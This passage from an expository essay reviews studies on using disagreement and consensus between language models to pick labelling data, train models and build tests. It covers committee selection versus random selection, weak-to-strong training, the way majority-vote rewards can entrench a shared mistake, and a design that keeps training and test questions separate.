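where KL(p ‖ m) = p log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m)). Two models with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a JSD of 0.53, while two with 0.6 and 0.4 have a JSD of only 0.03, although both pairs give opposite answers. A pair with 0.95 and 0.6 scores 0.14 even though both models answer "yes". A committee that ranks by JSD will therefore sometimes choose a question on which the models agree over one on which they narrowly disagree.

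### Comparisons with random selection

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) compared committee selection with random selection at the same labelling cost. The aim was to adapt BERT, a small, cheap text classifier, to detect hate speech in posts unlike those it had learned from. BERT and the language model Llama 3 8B formed the committee. Three public datasets gave six combinations of old and new data. The study tested five rules for choosing posts to label: two based on disagreement between the models, two based on the uncertainty of a single model, and random choice. Each rule could use up to 2,000 human labels, in batches of 200.

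Shubeli and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUROC, which here measures how well a classifier separates hateful posts from harmless ones. BERT began at 0.672 on the new data. Training it on Llama's confident labels, with no human help, raised this to 0.861. With 2,000 human labels as well, the best combination for each pair of datasets averaged 0.914. That average is slightly inflated because they used the test scores to pick the best combination.

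Whether BERT had first learned from Llama's labels mattered more than the rule for choosing posts, especially when human labels were few. In some of the six cases, a developer could use fewer labels by choosing the posts that Llama was unsure about. The study therefore offers little support for giving extra weight to disagreement, at least for this task and this pair of models.

Other recent experiments with different selection rules also show how difficult it is to improve on random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of training in which a model writes several replies, a judge compares two of them, and the model learns to favour the winner. It compared random pairs with pairs chosen partly by the model's uncertainty, using the same number of judgements for each method. Using uncertainty brought no consistent improvement over random selection,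 and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that a model's own fresh replies are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

The one exception came when Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to avoid harmful replies. With random selection, its average score on seven standard tests of general ability fell by 10 to 12 points for two of the judges, whereas with active selection it barely changed. Active selection did much less to protect the general abilities of stronger models. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

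Choosing only hard examples can also leave out much of what a model needs to learn. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared five measures of difficulty with random selection, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection often did as well or better. To find out why, they grouped similar training examples into clusters and compared the mix of clusters in each selection with that in the full data. Random selections always matched the full data most closely.

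Models tended to be less accurate the further their training selection was from the full mix, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Selection size may explain some of this, since a larger selection both covers more clusters and gives the model more to learn from. But a direct test also supported the link. Taking one example from each cluster worked at least as well as random selection on the three sets, and was the best method on a much more varied collection when the selection was small.

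A disagreement set could have the same weakness if most disputes concern one kind of question. He and colleagues reduced this risk when choosing remarks for their experts to label. For each label, they repeatedly picked the remark that added the most rival labels not yet covered, and used the degree of disagreement only to break ties. They also found that models from different companies disagreed more usefully than a single model playing different experts, whose answers varied little.

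### When a stronger model learns from a weaker one

A developer can also get labels from a second model instead of a person. In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues studied, a large model learns from a smaller model's answers and can become more accurate than the smaller model.

The running example shows why it helps if the two models differ. If the student copied all of the teacher's answers, it would stay at 70%. If it kept its own right answers and adopted the teacher's wherever only the teacher was right, it would be right on 550 + 300 = 850 questions, or 85%. Two identical models would gain nothing from each other. However, it is hard to identify which of the teacher's answers the student should adopt.

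Goel and colleagues tested this with four small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters as teachers and three larger ones of 7 to 9 billion as students. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Each teacher had already learned the task, so it began with higher accuracy than the student.

| Average over 180 training runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
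| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on the true answers | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the student trained on true answers gets right | 89.2% |

The students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and improvement was −0.85. Much of this came from differences in accuracy between teacher and student, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for 72% of the variation in improvement before the adjustment and about 12% of what remains after it.

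The students did more than copy their teachers' answers. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on true answers got right, the student trained on the teacher's answers was right 72% of the time. On questions that the teacher got right but the student trained on true answers got wrong, it was right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42% to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of it could be luck, since another student trained on true answers from a different random start would probably also get some of these questions right.

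The experiment doesn't prove that differences between models cause the improvement. Goel and colleagues point out that proving it would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The 180 runs also involve only seven models, so the runs aren't independent evidence. If models do become more alike as they improve, training one on another's outputs will help less.

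### Training on answers that several models share

A developer without labels can treat agreement as a substitute for correctness. Liu tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that solved 55% of the problems in MATH-500. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, Liu trained the model on up to two solutions whose final answer matched a target. The target was the model's own most common answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. Liu repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

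| Model and target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, own most common answer | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, other models' consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, true answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B, own most common answer | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B, other models' consensus | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B, true answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. On MATH-500, training the small model on the other models' consensus gave most of the improvement that training on true answers did, and three times as much as training on its own most common answer. But the small model lost accuracy on the other two tests. For the larger model, the other models' consensus was not clearly better than its own most common answer. Liu also tried a version of the 7B model that already solved 76% of MATH-500, and no training target improved it, including the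 true answers.

Liu attributes this to a weak model repeating its own mistakes, while other models make different ones. The other models' strength may matter as much. Two of the three had 7 billion parameters, far more than the small student but no more than the larger one, so their consensus was probably a much more accurate target for the small student.

Liu trained each version only once, and the table suggests that single runs vary a good deal. On GSM8K, the 7B model improved by 5.7 points with consensus as the target but by only 1.7 with true answers, which should be at least as good. On MATH-500, the 3-point difference between the small model's two label-free targets is 15 of the 500 questions.

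### How training entrenches a shared error

If the consensus is wrong, the model learns the wrong answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they rely less on independent evidence.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how rewarding the most common answer can reinforce a mistake. A model answers a question 32 times. Eighteen answers share one mistake, ten are right, and four contain other mistakes. Each of the 18 gets a reward of 1, and each of the other 14 gets 0. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used training method, then subtracts the average reward, 0.56, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.50. Each of the 18 wrong answers ends up with a score of +0.88, and each right answer with −1.13. Training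 on these scores makes the shared mistake more likely, so next time it will probably be the most common answer by a larger margin.

A high share of correct rewards can hide this problem. Suppose five of 32 answers share a mistake and the other 27 are all different and wrong. The system correctly gives nothing to the 27, so 84% of its rewards are right even though it is teaching a wrong answer. In one of Shen and colleagues' training runs, about 94% of the rewards were correct throughout, but in the last part of the run, 82% of the mistaken rewards went to wrong answers.

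Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* how such errors affect a model over time. For each mathematics problem in the training data, they sampled ten solutions from a small Qwen3 model and picked one with the most common answer. They showed this solution to a frozen copy of the original model and trained the model to match the copy's predictions on a new attempt. Accuracy on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, rose at first but fell sharply late in training. When they used the true answers to remove every training problem with a wrong consensus, accuracy stayed steady, which suggests that false consensus caused the fall.

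Guo and colleagues then added a penalty based on disagreement, which applies when a solution outside the largest group becomes more likely than it was in the original model. With the penalty, accuracy still declined late in training, but more gradually. The penalty doesn't identify right answers and may suppress one when the consensus is wrong, so they kept it weak.

The effect on final scores was small. Over five competitions, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0% before training, 53.7% after training on consensus alone and 54.6% with the penalty. On HMMT 2025, this model's final score was higher without the penalty, at 46.0% against 44.6%. That is hard to reconcile with a sharp fall late in training, unless the scores come from an earlier point. For the smaller model, the penalty raised the average by either 0.8 or 1.8 points, because the paper reports two different averages for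 consensus alone.

Taking more samples helped little. Going from five to ten samples raised the smaller model's average from 35.1% to 35.3%, and going to 20 added less than 0.2 points.

Shen and colleagues used outside evidence instead. They trained a separate checker on labelled problems that the main model would not practise on, giving extra weight to majority answers that were wrong and minority answers that were right. The checker could reject the most common answer, accept the second most common, or leave the problem out. On the same 92,160 answers, it reduced reward errors from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73% of the rewards for wrong answers but also withheld more rewards from right ones. In all nine comparisons, the main model became more accurate than with majority rewards alone. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4%.

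Both studies measured disagreement among repeated answers from one model. A panel of different models should agree on a wrong answer less often, but when all of them make the same mistake, training on their consensus would still teach the wrong answer.

### Should one set serve for both training and testing?

The argument for using the same disagreement set to train a model and to compare two models is that labels are expensive. Training benefits from questions that a model gets wrong, and comparing two models requires labels only where they disagree, so both uses call for the same questions. Dividing the set makes each part less useful. In the running example, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the two models is about 3.4 percentage points with all 360 disputes and about 4.8 with half of them.

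The clearest objection is that training on the questions spoils the test. If model A memorised the right answers to all 360 disputes, it would score 91% on the 1,000 questions and appear to lead model B by 21 points, but it might be no better than before on new questions. Testers would need questions that A had never seen to tell memorisation from improvement.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that selecting questions by disagreement also raises the share of ambiguous or possibly mislabelled examples in a benchmark. If 20 of the 1,000 questions are ambiguous and the models split on 15 of them, ambiguous questions make up 2% of the whole test but 4% of the disagreement set. In the review of word meanings by three lexicographers, 15% of the contested items had no defensible label. If reviewers must choose an answer anyway, a model trained on the set learns their arbitrary choice, and a test built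 from the set rewards it.

Ambiguous questions are sometimes worth keeping. Where an organisation needs a consistent rule, as in the tutoring project, disputed cases show which rules the experts still have to settle. A question that lacks the information needed to answer it is no use for training or for finding unsettled rules.

The third objection is that training on disputed questions makes comparing the models less useful for finding errors. If both models learned the right answers to all 360 disputed questions, they would agree on all 1,000. They would still share 90 errors, and comparing their answers would reveal none of them. If only A learned the 360 answers, the models would still disagree on 210 questions, but A would be right on all of them, so the disagreements would reveal none of A's remaining errors.

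The effect on new questions would probably be smaller. Suppose that training removes half of the errors in A that B can expose and none of those they share. For every 1,000 new questions, A would then make 195 errors instead of 300, and B would expose 105 of them, or 54% instead of 70%. This is still an improvement, because A makes fewer errors and the number that B cannot expose stays at 90. But a reviewer who relied on the old 70% would overestimate the share of A's errors that the comparison exposes.

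These objections don't have equal support. The first follows from what a test is for, though how much a model memorises depends on the training. The second has direct evidence, because reviewers have found many defective items among disputed ones. The third is only an argument so far, because none of the training experiments above measured how often two models disagreed before and after one of them learned from their disputes.

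### A design that keeps the two uses apart

A developer can use disagreement for both purposes by dividing the questions and replacing the test over time. With the running example, the steps are:

1. **Split the questions at random before adjudication.** Each half of the 1,000 has about 180 disputes and 320 agreed questions. If the split came later, someone could move the clearest questions into one half. Rewordings of one question, or questions about the same document, have to stay together. He and colleagues, for example, took their training and test remarks from different tutoring sessions.
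2. **Adjudicate both halves by the same rules.** Reviewers should not know which half a question belongs to. Questions with no single answer come out of both halves.
3. **Seal the test half.** Nobody should use it to choose training data, settings or the moment to stop training. Even picking the best of several finished models by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is.
4. **Add agreed questions to both halves.** A random 100 in each half would be enough to start with. In training, they widen the coverage and include some shared errors. In the test, they make it possible to estimate accuracy.
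5. **Renew the set.** After training, run the new model and a different partner on fresh questions, and build a new sealed test from them. The old test questions can then become training data.

The fourth step makes each label in the training half somewhat less likely to correct an error. A model would be wrong on about 119 of the 280 questions (180 disputes and 100 agreed questions), or 43%. This is below the 58% for disputes alone but above the 30% for random questions.

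In the test half, the tester has to weight the disputed and agreed questions by their shares of all questions. Suppose a model is right on 75 of the 180 disputed questions and 86 of the 100 agreed ones. Its raw score is 161 out of 280, or 58%. The weighted estimate is 0.36 × 75/180 + 0.64 × 86/100 = 0.70, or 70%, which matches its true accuracy.

This design requires 560 labels in the first round, compared with 360 for a single disagreement set. The last step makes up for some of the extra labeling, because the developer eventually trains on every test label too. A developer who can't collect that many labels could label fewer disputes in the training half, which makes training less effective but doesn't make the test misleading.

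Pandia and colleagues' results support adding questions on which the models agree, for coverage, although they selected questions by difficulty rather than disagreement. None of the studies above tested the whole design or showed that renewing the pair of models restores the lost signal. An experiment could train two copies of a current model, one on labelled questions where it disagrees with a partner model and the other on the same number of labelled random questions. Testing both copies on fresh random questions would show which training set improved accuracy more. Comparing each copy with the original partner would show whether training on disagreements had left a larger share of the remaining errors hidden because both models give the same wrong answer.
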